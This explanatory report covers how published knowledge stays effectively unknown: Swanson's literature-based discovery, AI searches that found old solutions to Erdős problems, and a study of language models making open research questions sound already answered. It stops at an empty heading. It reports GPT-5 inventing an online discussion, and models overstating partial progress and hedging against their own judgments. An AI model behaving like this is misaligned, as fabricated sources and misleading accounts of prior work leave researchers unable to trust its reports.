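# Technologies hidden in plain sight: how published knowledge stays effectively unknown

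## What "effectively unknown" means

Some published knowledge goes unused although nobody hides it. Anyone can look it up in a library or online, but the people whose decisions it would change carry on without it. Information scientists and a few philosophers have written about this gap since at least the 1970s, mostly with examples from medicine and library work. The gap concerns both observers, such as analysts, regulators, investors or researchers trying to judge what is known and who may act, and actors, the people or organisations that might put a published result to use.

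### Secret and effectively unknown

Knowledge is effectively unknown when anyone can access it, but the people who could use it or need to respond to it do not know it. This differs from secrecy, in which the holders of knowledge deliberately restrict access to it.

Information is a secret when someone intends to keep it from others. *A Sign on a Tree* (Ma, 2015) describes "private information", a meaning that a few people share and others lack. People can create it on purpose, as when a schoolboy writes a codebook so that only his friends can read his messages. They can also create it by accident, as when a man turns his coffee cup upside down to show that he has had enough, and his family understands but a houseguest is baffled until someone explains. Only the codebook is a secret, because the family doesn't withhold the cup's meaning from a guest who asks.

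Whether a result is already known or effectively unknown depends on the group in question. Suppose fifty machine-learning specialists consider it routine that brief retraining removes a certain safeguard from a model, and have said so in their papers for years. If no regulator has read those papers, the result is common knowledge among the specialists but effectively unknown among regulators.

One example is an idea from the information scientist Don Swanson, who argued in the 1980s that published papers imply findings nobody has noticed. Spasser (1997), in *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge*, traced who cited Swanson and for what, and found significant attention in library and information science. Researchers in artificial intelligence built a line of work, automatic hypothesis generation, on his idea. Yet philosophers of knowledge hardly know it, according to Elbakyan (2024),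 in *Концепция неоткрытого знания Дона Р. Суонсона и искусственный интеллект*, a Russian article on Swanson's concept and AI. She suggests this is because he published in journals of information science, librarianship, medicine and biology, not philosophy.

Whether a published result is effectively unknown depends on the purpose it would serve as well as on the group. The philosopher and librarian Patrick Wilson defined needed information as information whose absence leads to a worse decision, and he insisted that this is a question of fact, separate from what anyone feels they want. White illustrates the point in the encyclopedia article *Patrick Wilson* with a bank customer whose cheque has bounced. The news bears on the customer's affairs even if he ignores the bank's alerts. A film enthusiast who has never heard of some collection of old films is missing something interesting, but doesn't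 make a worse decision as a result. Similarly, a regulator who has learned that a safeguard can be removed knows enough to stop relying on it. She may still not know what the removal costs or how much skill it takes, in which case the published result remains effectively unknown to her for the purpose of estimating how many people could do it.

### Where the idea comes from

Wilson (1977) observed in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance* that the public stock of knowledge leaves out much of what individuals know, because people never make it public, but also includes knowledge that "may be known to no one at all." For example, a discovery made a hundred years ago can survive in the published record although nobody now alive has looked at it.

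Wilson also argued that supplying documents does not supply knowledge. He predicted that the quality of decisions would not change significantly even if everyone had instant access to every document in the world, because the main deterrent is the time and effort it takes to use documents already in hand. He wrote before the web, and search engines have since made documents much easier to find. They have done less to reduce the work of reading and using them, so his argument still largely applies.

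What Wilson calls "public knowledge" need not be true. Ma quotes him as allowing that part of it may turn out to be false, and may even be under strong suspicion already. His standard, as White reports it, is the best view of the world that people can construct at a given time by their own best procedures of criticism. An observer who finds a neglected paper therefore still has to check whether its claims are true.

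Swanson's "Undiscovered Public Knowledge" (1986) starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientific knowledge belongs to a world of objective theories, problems and arguments, distinct from anyone's state of mind (Popper, 1968). Swanson reasoned that if knowledge can exist without a knower, people can publish something that still awaits discovery. Elbakyan describes the three thought experiments Swanson used to support this.

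In the simplest case, scientists accept the hypothesis that all swans are white. Researchers in remote places, unaware of the hypothesis, report a group of black swans in a local journal. The refutation has been published, but nobody knows it. In another case, one group of scientists shows that process A causes result B, and an unconnected group shows that B causes C. The link from A to C then follows from the literature, although no paper states it. Swanson's best-known example joined papers on fish oil with papers on Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder. In the last case, several independent experiments are weak tests of the same hypothesis. Each leaves room for some other explanation, so none persuades anyone, but together they would rule out the alternatives. Elbakyan's example is the link between smoking and cancer, which people long doubted because each kind of evidence looked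 insufficient alone.

Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, added two more forms: an existing solution to an analogous problem elsewhere, and a correlation between factors that nobody has looked for.

Swanson used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for what published work implies but nobody has found or put together. It is the extreme case of effectively unknown knowledge, because everyone lacks it. The broader category also includes a result that one paper states outright and fifty people know.

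The thought experiments establish that the record can hold more than anyone knows, but not how much more. The A-B-C case is also weaker than it looks, because A may raise B too little to affect C, or may act against C by another route. The two literatures therefore yield a hypothesis that someone must test. An inference that seems new may also have been suggested already in literature that the search missed, as Davies (1990) pointed out in *Generating New Knowledge by Retrieving Information*. Wilson himself came to treat the extent of the problem as unsettled. If communication in research worked efficiently, each specialty would reflect all the relevant information available to it. In *Communication efficiency in research and development*, Wilson (1993) noted that the evidence seems to contradict this, but argued that it is inconclusive.

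### Restricted or open, noticed or unnoticed

Access to knowledge may be restricted or open, and a given group may or may not have noticed that the knowledge exists. These two conditions vary independently, so there are four combinations.

Hydrogen bombs are an example of restricted access and noticed existence, because governments classify how to build them but everyone knows they exist. With restricted access and unnoticed existence, outsiders don't know there is anything to ask for. *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), an essay from Elicit, a company that makes software for searching research papers, describes such a case. A research group had worked for years on how genes pass between viruses that infect bacteria, and had confirmed its hypothesis by experiment but not yet published it. The finding came to wider attention partly because Google's AI Co-Scientist, a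 system for generating hypotheses, proposed the same mechanism when the group tested the system.

Knowledge is effectively unknown when it is public but unnoticed, as the evidence on fish oil was before Swanson connected the findings. Most textbook knowledge, such as the fact that smoking causes lung cancer, is both public and noticed.

An observer can easily confuse a secret with a neglected paper, because he has not heard of either. Learning a secret requires a request to the holder, a clearance, or a legal power to compel disclosure, while a neglected paper only has to be found and read. An observer who mistakes the paper for a secret may spend months negotiating for something available in a library. Worse, he may assume that nobody outside a small circle could act on it. The opposite mistake is to search the open literature for something its holders have never released, and to conclude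 from the empty result that it does not exist.

Wilson called an empty search a "negative success" when the makers of the index have stated what they covered and how they selected it, so that a reader can infer that no matching document exists within that range. Otherwise the search is inconclusive. Even a negative success rules out only published documents, and someone may still hold the answer privately.

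Some knowledge falls between these cases. MacIver (2020) calls knowledge "ghost knowledge" when it is easy to discover with trusted access to a community's experts and almost inaccessible without it. He gives the example of an identity in linear algebra that some physicists came upon in their own work and that later became the subject of a survey paper. Nobody guards such knowledge, but outsiders may need to ask someone about it because they don't know the words to search for. Some alchemists, by contrast, deliberately limited who could learn a teaching. As Elbakyan recounts, they split it into pieces and spread it over several treatises for the reader to reassemble. Their intent makes the teaching a secret by the definition above, but a patient reader with all the treatises could learn it without anyone's permission.

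Asking about a neglected result, or searching for it, can also make it better known. An observer who points others to it may give it the audience it lacked, a risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

Neither remedy helps with lost knowledge, because no usable record of it survives. A forgotten paper still exists, so a search can recover it. Bawden's editorial *Forgotten and undiscovered knowledge* called identifying these two kinds of knowledge a major challenge for the coming decades. Other knowledge was never written down. It includes tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice or from one another, and someone can read every paper on a technique without finding it.

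### Six stages from publication to use

"Unknown" is too coarse a word for judging a particular case, because a result goes unused if it fails at any of six stages. It must be accessible, findable, read, recognised as important, understood well enough to reproduce, and usable by someone with means and motive. The ordering is this report's working device, not an established model, although Wilson described many of the obstacles.

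A document is accessible if members of the group can lawfully and practically get hold of it. A subscription fee can put an article out of reach of a reader whose library does not subscribe. The article is still not secret, because the publisher will sell it to anyone.

A library can own a document that its readers cannot find. Wilson knew of valuable books that readers could not find in the catalogue because library policy was to list the series by name and leave out the individual books. Readers can also miss documents when they rely on subject headings. White cites a 1955 check by the information scientist Eugene Garfield, who found 23 papers that had cited a classic paper about the "general adaptation syndrome", many of them offering evidence for its theory from other fields. None of the 23 appeared under "Adaptation" in the main medical index, so a reader who searched under that obvious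 heading would have missed them all.

Someone then has to read the document. Wilson classified people by how many documents they will study together for a single decision, and supposed that the largest group will study none and the next largest just one. Researchers, too, attend to what affects their own projects and may ignore the rest, which he thought quite compatible with doing good research. Software that summarises papers may lower this barrier, though the user still has to ask it the right question.

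A reader may finish a paper without seeing its value. If the paper is heavily used or cited after long neglect, this is called delayed recognition. Elicit attributes some of these cases to papers being ahead of their time. The same essay acknowledges that other papers are deservedly obscure because they are poor. From the outside, the two kinds of paper look alike for years.

Recognising that a result matters is far easier than reproducing it. Wilson wrote that most of the documents in a complete library would be incomprehensible to him. Technical vocabulary and foreign languages are part of the reason. A reader who understands every sentence may still lack the background to judge the claims or the practical skill to repeat the work.

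Finally, people need both resources and a reason to use a result. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but a person without suitable hardware can do little with them. People also choose not to use information they know is available. Wilson (1995), in *Unused relevant information in research and development*, attributed this to overload and to deliberate policy, as when a team decides in advance not to draw on some body of work. A result that a group has understood and then dropped is unused but not unknown to that group, and an observer should record the two differently. A change in budget or incentives can lead the group to use the result quickly, without any new reading.

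The drug baricitinib shows how fast the later stages can go once there is a motive, in this case the COVID-19 pandemic. Regulators had already approved it for rheumatoid arthritis. According to Elicit, in late January 2020 researchers at the company BenevolentAI searched for existing drugs that might treat severe COVID-19, using databases of relations between drugs, proteins and diseases that they had already built from the literature. Within two days they had cut 378 candidates to six, and they chose baricitinib for its safety record and its strong binding to a protein found in cells susceptible to the virus. After a clinical trial, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised emergency use by November. Elicit says that discoveries from the literature that lead to trials and approved drugs are still "few and far between".

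## Checking whether a result is already public

An observer who comes across an unfamiliar result needs to know whether it has already been published. If it was published years ago, others may already be using it, and the observer can look for signs of that. If it has never been published, it may be a new discovery or a secret that someone accidentally revealed.

The best-documented cases are in mathematics. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023 because he had trouble tracking which had been solved and which forgotten, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The site now lists more than 1,200 problems and marks each as open or solved. Since October 2025, researchers and hobbyists have run language models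 over the list and found that many problems marked open already had published answers. Mathematical statements are exact, so experts can usually agree whether an old paper answers a question, but matches will be more doubtful in most other fields.

### How to search

The observer should first write the result down precisely, then restate it in words other groups might have used. Someone checking whether brief retraining removes a model's safeguard would need to search for "fine-tuning" as well as "retraining", and for "refusals" as well as "safeguards". Recent labels are little help in finding older papers. The problem numbers on Bloom's site, for example, date only from 2024.

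The answer may also be part of a broader result. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes several examples, including Erdős Problem 515, which concerns an integral involving an entire function, a function that is smooth everywhere on the complex plane. A 1984 paper settles the problem with a theorem about subharmonic functions, a wider class. That paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, and a search for the integral would probably have missed it.

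Another approach is to look for results that imply the answer in a step or two. Problem 750 concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Erdős wanted a certain kind of infinite graph in which every group of *m* points contains nearly *m*/2 points with no lines among them. In a graph constructed in a 1982 paper, every such group contains nearly *m* points that split into two sides, with no lines inside either side. The larger side has at least half of those points, which answers part of Erdős's problem. GPT-5 supplied that last step while searching, which an ordinary search engine could not have done.

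It helps to follow citations back from a relevant paper to its sources and forward from the paper that posed the question to the papers that cite it. A forward search doesn't depend on how an indexer classified the citing papers, which is why Garfield could find work on the adaptation syndrome that was scattered across the medical index. It can be slow, though. Erdős and a co-author posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has roughly 700 citations.

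Problem 1043 shows why the observer should read the papers themselves and trace their sources. Pommerenke dealt with it in 1961, in a brief comment between two theorems. The review of his paper in MathSciNet, a database mathematicians rely on, doesn't mention the comment. Most of the proof is in one of his earlier papers, which is in German.

Specialists can supply what MacIver calls ghost knowledge, which outsiders lack the words to search for. But even the person who knows a problem best may forget what is public. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, describes First Proof, a test of ten problems that eleven mathematicians took from their own unpublished work. They first tried the problems on language models to check that no answers were in the training data. A solution to one problem soon surfaced online anyway. Martin Hairer,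 who had posed it, had overlooked a partial proof on his own website that an internet archive had preserved.

Finally, the observer should record the date of the search, the wordings and languages tried, the databases covered, the citations followed, the people asked, and the closest match found and what it leaves unanswered. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether an empty result came from a week of searching or ten minutes. Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others now post failed AI searches on the pages of individual problems. Bubeck and colleagues call such a post a "soft certificate" that the published literature probably holds no solution.

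Language models can combine several of these steps, because the user can enter the statement itself instead of guessing a search phrase. Specialised tools do something similar. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Matlas, which searches by meaning over 8.51 million mathematical statements from about 435,000 papers and 1,900 textbooks. Someone must still check that the result found matches the statement. The 1984 theorem answers problem 515 only if its definition of "subharmonic" allows for points where the function drops to minus infinity, and confirming this took a careful reading.

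### What "open" means on Bloom's site

The site lists a problem as "open" when Bloom does not know of a solution. On the problem pages, he warns that there may be literature he doesn't know about and asks readers to search for themselves before putting significant effort into a problem. Bubeck and colleagues take the label to mean, in practice, that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and has not found one.

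Mathematicians have lost time working on problems that were already solved. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney, now at Columbia University, worked for a while on Erdős problem 490 and recommended it to other students. He eventually found that a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős" had solved it.

In October 2025 Sawhney was browsing the site and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. According to Howlett, he entered it into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He then worked with Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, to put every "open" problem to GPT-5. They told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, despite the problem's status on the site. They found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. They saw no invented references, although the model sometimes overstated partial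 progress.

OpenAI staff made this work sound quite different when they announced it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. "Found" can mean worked out or looked up, but "previously unsolved" led readers to think GPT-5 had worked out the solutions itself. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", and the researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake. The paper that followed in November, which Weil co-wrote, lists the ten as previously published solutions.

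The misreporting obscured a useful finding. In a single project, a general-purpose model had found ten answers, some of them decades old, that were effectively unknown to the people working on the problems.

### The Gemini study

Two months later, Google DeepMind ran a larger exercise, described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). An agent called Aletheia, built on the Gemini Deep Think model, attempted all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. It could either prove a result or cite an existing solution. It also checked its own answers, because the team did not have enough experts to read 700 attempts.

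| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers not found in earlier literature | 4 |

Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the remaining 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed, and another 50 were correct only under a reading that missed the problem's point and often made it trivial. Sometimes the error was in the source, as with problem 75, which Aletheia solved as the site stated it. The site had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated his own problem there. An observer can therefore search for, or even prove, the wrong claim without making a mathematical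 error.

Nine of the 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature. Aletheia had cited the existing solution for five of them. It had produced its own proofs for the other four, and the people checking its work then found earlier proofs.

Feng and colleagues were surprised that the longest and hardest part of their work was finding out whether the answers already existed and whether they addressed the intended problem. At one point they counted nine novel solutions, but the number fell as they searched further and showed the answers privately to outside experts. The first version of the paper listed five novel solutions and eight from the literature. After publication, one more was reclassified, leaving four novel solutions and nine from the literature. Each time, the count fell because a solution was found in the literature, not because of a mathematical error. They describe even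 the final four as an upper bound.

Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They think the right expert could easily have settled any of them, except possibly problem 1051. They also suggest that mathematicians may have found some of the four remaining answers years ago and thought them too minor to publish.

### Three overlooked answers

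An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Erdős Problem 1089. The paper's authors seem not to have realised that they were settling a question of Erdős's, so a search for papers about the problem would not have found the remark. Howlett credits Gemini with the discovery, but Feng and colleagues say that Aletheia produced its own solution and human checkers found the remark afterwards.

The answer to problem 333 was in a more obvious place, a 1977 paper by Erdős himself. Early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof from GPT-5.2 to Bloom's site. He and his friend Liam Price believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem on its own. A few hours later, Quanta Magazine reports, another user pointed out the 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on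 the site to search the literature more carefully.

Aletheia found a simple counterexample for problem 397, and others later reached the same one with GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's proof system, Aristotle. Someone then noticed that the problem was a variant of one from the 2012 contest that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Thousands of students may have practised on the contest problem, but few researchers would think to check such a source, and a search limited to research journals would have found nothing.

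People sometimes publish an answer before anyone asks the question. In 1947, Marshall Hall published a counterexample to the conjecture in Erdős problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it. Following citations forward from Erdős's paper could not have led to Hall's.

Tao keeps a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. By February 2026, according to Howlett, it showed that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly through literature search. Feng and colleagues, writing the same month, counted only eight problems that language models had newly solved on their own and two that they had partly solved.

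Models have since produced more new mathematics. In May 2026 a separate DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, and OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in the plane. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, of which 685 were open. By 17 October 2026 it listed 1,221, with 576 resolved and 645 open, according to a database snapshot in *Erdős problems in the AI era*. That is roughly 150 more solved problems in a year, but the totals do not distinguish new proofs from old proofs that someone found, or AI work from human work.

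### Why a failed search is weak evidence

A single paper can establish that a result is public, but no number of failed searches can establish that it is not. How much a failed search should change an observer's mind depends on two quantities. Call *p* the chance, before searching, that the result is already published, and *d* the chance that the search would find it if it is. After an empty search, the chance that the result is published anyway is

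*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

The Gemini study gives a rough estimate of *p* for one kind of result. Aletheia produced its own correct proof for eight problems, in whole or in part, and four of these already had published solutions, so *p* was about one half. If a search that finds four out of five published answers turns up nothing, there is still a one in six chance that the result is public, or one in three if the search finds only half of them.

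These figures don't represent research in general. Feng and colleagues say that work by human mathematicians very rarely turns out to duplicate earlier results in this way, and they attribute the high rate here to the solutions' simplicity. *p* would be much lower for a major new theorem, but it could well be high for a small technical trick in machine learning, because people often mention such tricks in passing.

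*d* is harder to judge, since the searcher never learns what the search missed. The searcher can estimate it by searching the same way for comparable results that are known to be published, including some from side comments and foreign-language papers, and counting how many turn up. After a failed search, trying another vocabulary or asking someone in a neighbouring field adds more than repeating the search in the same words or with the same model, which adds little because it tends to miss the same papers.

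*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics that Tao co-wrote, points out that a computer's line-by-line check of a proof can establish that a statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement is new or captures the problem someone cared about. The survey also discusses PriorProof, a test of whether a proof technique already occurs in a dated collection of formal proofs. Jiang and colleagues caution that a technique's absence from the collection does not certify it as new.

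### When a model repeats published work without credit

A language model can also reproduce a published result without naming the source, which makes an old result look like a discovery. Bubeck and colleagues report a case from the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 how few checks a certain error-correcting code needs, a question they had been curious about for years. The model first defended a wrong answer, at one point inventing an online discussion in which one of them had supposedly asked about the problem. When they challenged it, GPT-5 produced an elegant proof that the code needs at least half as many checks as there are points in an associated graph. They then found, without using the model, a construction that needs no more than that.

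They soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same exact answer online nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's half of the proof was identical to his. A later query to GPT-5 Pro for information about the question returned Alon's paper by name. It therefore makes sense to ask about sources in a new session, separate from any request to solve the problem.

Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's reasoning logs for the four solutions it had rediscovered and found no sign that it had taken them directly from the earlier papers. But they could not rule out that the model had absorbed the solutions in training or through an intermediate source. Even new proofs may draw substantially on earlier ones. Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, who had a part in four of the new solutions from GPT-5.2 Pro, stresses that their arguments closely follow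 earlier human work.

A literature search cannot settle disputes over credit for unpublished work. In August 2026, OpenAI released its model Astra's solutions to ten open problems. Liu reports that researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

This means an observer can sometimes learn a paper's contents without finding the paper. People who have never heard of Alon's paper can get its main argument from model output that does not mention him, and so learn the result while the paper stays effectively unknown to them.

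### When a new question sounds old

Language models can also make the opposite mistake, making an unstudied question sound largely answered. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested this with 40 research questions from papers that were accepted at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling and had appeared after the models were trained. Zyskind blocked each paper from the search results and limited the models to work available before the submission deadline, so the right answer was always that nobody had yet studied the question.

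Each model answered twice, in separate sessions. In the "normal" condition, a researcher about to start a project asked whether the question had already been studied. In the "forced" condition, the model had to answer yes or no and give a probability, using the papers it had retrieved the first time. Two other AI models then sorted the normal answers into "studied", "open" and "hedged". An answer counted as hedged if, for example, it called the question open but said most of it had been done in related work. The reporting gap is the percentage of forced answers that are "no" minus the percentage of normal answers that are plainly "open".

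| Model | Judged unstudied when forced (%) | Said so plainly in normal answers (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98 | 8 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 38 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 35 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 48 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98 | 68 | 30 |

All 40 questions were open, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100% in the first column. Zyskind therefore also used questions with known answers and altered versions that no paper answered. The forced judgments were 89 to 99% accurate on this mixed set, so the models could tell answered questions from open ones. When an answering paper was available, they plainly reported in 88 to 100% of normal answers that the question had already been studied. The vague answers were mostly to open questions.

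Much of the problem came from models overstating how well the closest paper answered the question. On the 40 new questions, the models claimed 43 times that a paper answered the question or nearly did. Astra checked these claims independently and rejected 34. When the models had to check the papers separately, they withdrew 31 of those 34 claims. In another experiment, Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that only shared the topic, and hedging on open questions fell from 61% to 33%. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps.

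Zyskind's correction is to build the answer from the model's separate judgments. In a fixed template, the yes-or-no verdict comes first, followed by an explanation of what the closest paper leaves unanswered and a list of the other papers as related work. This raised the rate at which Astra plainly reported that a question was open from 8% to 95%. In a comparison where every model received the same papers, the template raised the rate from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to begin with their judgment raised it only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly solved.

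An observer can get some of the benefit by changing the question. "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps of any phrasing Zyskind tried. Asking which published studies had addressed the question, and what they found, raised Astra's plain reporting from 3% to 80% on a set of 30 open questions. Having the model check the full text of the papers it cites also helps. When Astra checked only abstracts, it dropped some papers that did answer a question.

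The study has several weaknesses. Most of the questions concern machine learning, and Zyskind relied on peer reviewers and further searches to establish that the questions were open, although either may have missed earlier work. AI models graded the answers and the cited papers. They also simulated the human readers, so the effect on researchers' decisions is unknown. After a hedged answer, the simulated readers almost never advised dropping a project, but in 84% of cases they advised explaining what was new about it, compared with 23% after a plain answer.

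The corrected answer is also only as reliable as the model's judgment, which depends on which papers it has seen. Zyskind tested Astra on 40 questions that published papers had answered, but withheld those papers. For 14 of the questions, the model also could not recall the paper from training. It classified only about three of those 14 as studied and the rest as open.

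## Finding out why a public result went unnoticed

Published results go unused for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. For example, a translation helps if readers don't know the language, but not if specialists have already read the result and rejected it. An observer can check for at least six causes, and several may apply to the same result.

| Cause | Sign | Case |
|---|---|---|
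| Separate specialities | Two groups of papers bear on one problem but do not cite each other | Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome |
| Language or vocabulary | The result turns up once someone searches in another language or with a synonym | "Raynaud disease" and "Raynaud phenomenon" |
| Obscure outlet | People who come across the result use it, but few ever do | The passing remark that answers Erdős problem 1089 |
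| Conflict with accepted belief | Specialists mention the claim mainly to dismiss it | Stomach bacteria and ulcers |
| No visible use yet | Readers accept the result but have nothing to apply it to | Allan Cormack's X-ray calculations |
| Missing complementary technology | Using the result takes some other tool that does not exist yet | Pyotr Ufimtsev's diffraction theory |

A good way to test a suspected cause is to look for people it did not affect. If Russian engineers also ignored a paper published in Russian, language cannot be the whole explanation. If the specialists who received an obscure journal did nothing with an article in it, the journal's small circulation probably mattered less than it seems.

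### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Researchers cope with a growing literature by splitting into specialities, each small enough for one person to follow. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, a ten-year update to Swanson's original article, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) argue that this leaves the connections between specialities unexamined. The number of possible connections also grows much faster than the number of specialities, from 45 pairs among ten specialities to 4,950 among a hundred.

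Swanson looked for chains from A through B to C that no paper stated. He began with research on Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers tighten in the cold and cut off the blood supply. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes his steps. Starting from the disease (C), he found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells (B). He then searched the literature on blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil (A) made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's, although nobody had said so in print.

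Swanson also had to check that the connection was new. Garfield, in Clarivate's *Linking literatures* (1994), calls this the "exclusionary" part of the method, as opposed to the "exploratory" search for links. Swanson used a citation index to see whether papers in either group cited the other, or whether any third paper cited both. In a 1987 article he compared 25 papers on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. These were only the papers central to his argument. No citations or other bibliographic clues pointed to the connection between the two groups.

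As Swanson and Smalheiser accept, a doctor could still have had the idea and never written it down.

Small and Garfield (1989), in a letter to the journal that published Swanson's article, objected that he had defined a connection too narrowly. He had looked for direct citations and for papers cited together, but a third group of papers, on blood, might link the two literatures indirectly. They had seen this happen with research on AIDS and on a human leukaemia virus. The two clusters of papers were several citation links apart one year and merged later, when researchers discovered that a virus caused AIDS. An observer who finds no direct citations should check for intermediate literatures before concluding that two fields are isolated.

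### The trial of 32 patients

Researchers at Albany Medical College reported a clinical trial of fish oil for Raynaud's at a conference in 1988, two years after Swanson published the hypothesis. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson presented the trial as support for his method. The full paper, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah's *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), reports a more limited result.

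The team randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither patients nor staff knew which. They cooled the patients' fingers in water baths and timed how long blood flow took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, but not those whose Raynaud's was secondary to another illness, such as scleroderma.

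In the primary group, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack at a later visit in five of 11 patients on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. They report a p-value of 0.05, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives about 0.16 on the same counts. The researchers also provoked these attacks in a laboratory, and fewer attacks there would not necessarily mean fewer in everyday life.

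The trial supports a link from A to C in some patients, but it isn't strong evidence for the whole chain. DiGiacomo and his co-authors cite the response of blood vessels to a poor blood supply as a reason for trying fish oil, and their abstract does not report blood viscosity. The oil may have worked by a different mechanism from the one that led Swanson to it.

By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had described seven such examples. The best supported was a link between magnesium deficiency and migraine, which Swanson inferred from 11 indirect connections. More than 12 research groups later reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took magnesium. Another example concerned the drug indomethacin. Some studies suggested that it protects against Alzheimer's disease, but an indirect connection suggested that it might make patients' thinking worse. The seven examples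 show that the method can work, but not how often, because there is no matching count of failed hypotheses.

### Why the method produces so many false links

Swanson chose his B terms carefully. A computer that follows every shared term finds far too many connections, because common terms link almost everything. *Is automatic detection of hidden knowledge an anomaly?* (Preiss, 2019) points out, for example, that nearly all reports of clinical trials mention "patients", "trials" or "weeks". A single term that appears alongside 1,000 others links them into 499,500 pairs, most of them meaningless.

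In *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, Preiss and Stevenson (2017) used software to extract relations such as "X treats Y" from medical abstracts published through 2005, then generated every pair of terms (A and C) linked to the same third term (B). They scored the pairs by checking which first appeared as stated relations in abstracts from 2006 to 2015.

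| | Synonyms merged only | With their best filter |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs | 1.05 billion | 131 million |
| Pairs that later appeared in print | 526,363 | 213,193 |
| Share of candidates that later appeared | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| Share of later relations that the method had proposed | 44% | 18% |

The best filter drops a link when both of its terms have very many other links. It makes the list eight times shorter but loses more than half of the links that later interested someone. Preiss and Stevenson note that some of the apparent failures may be real links that nobody had published by 2015, or facts too obvious to publish. Later publication also doesn't show that a link was important.

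Cleaner data does not solve the problem. Preiss generated pairs from relations that people had entered by hand in a medical thesaurus, and one release still produced 5.7 million. Many automatically generated links are true but generally known, so she tried software that picks out unusual ones, but 2.4 million remained.

Filtering can remove the link someone needs. When Preiss and Stevenson tested whether their system could recover the fish-oil discovery, the only terms directly linking fish oil to Raynaud disease were "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". One reason was that the thesaurus gives "Raynaud disease" and "Raynaud phenomenon" separate codes, and some of the expected evidence was under the second. The software had also failed to extract some relations from the text. Chains with two intermediate terms did lead through blood viscosity, much as Small and Garfield had suggested, but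 allowing such chains across the whole literature raised the total to 3.7 billion pairs.

The method is much more manageable when the user already suspects a connection and wants to know what might explain it, or starts from one narrow topic. With the best filter, an average term had about 2,200 candidate links. Swanson and Smalheiser always meant to keep a human expert involved. Their program, Arrowsmith, compared words in article titles, ignored about 5,000 uninformative words, and left the user to judge the rest. Even so, biomedical researchers were slow to adopt the approach, according to The Scientist's *Program Uncovers Hidden Connections in the Literature*.

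### Disbelief and lack of use

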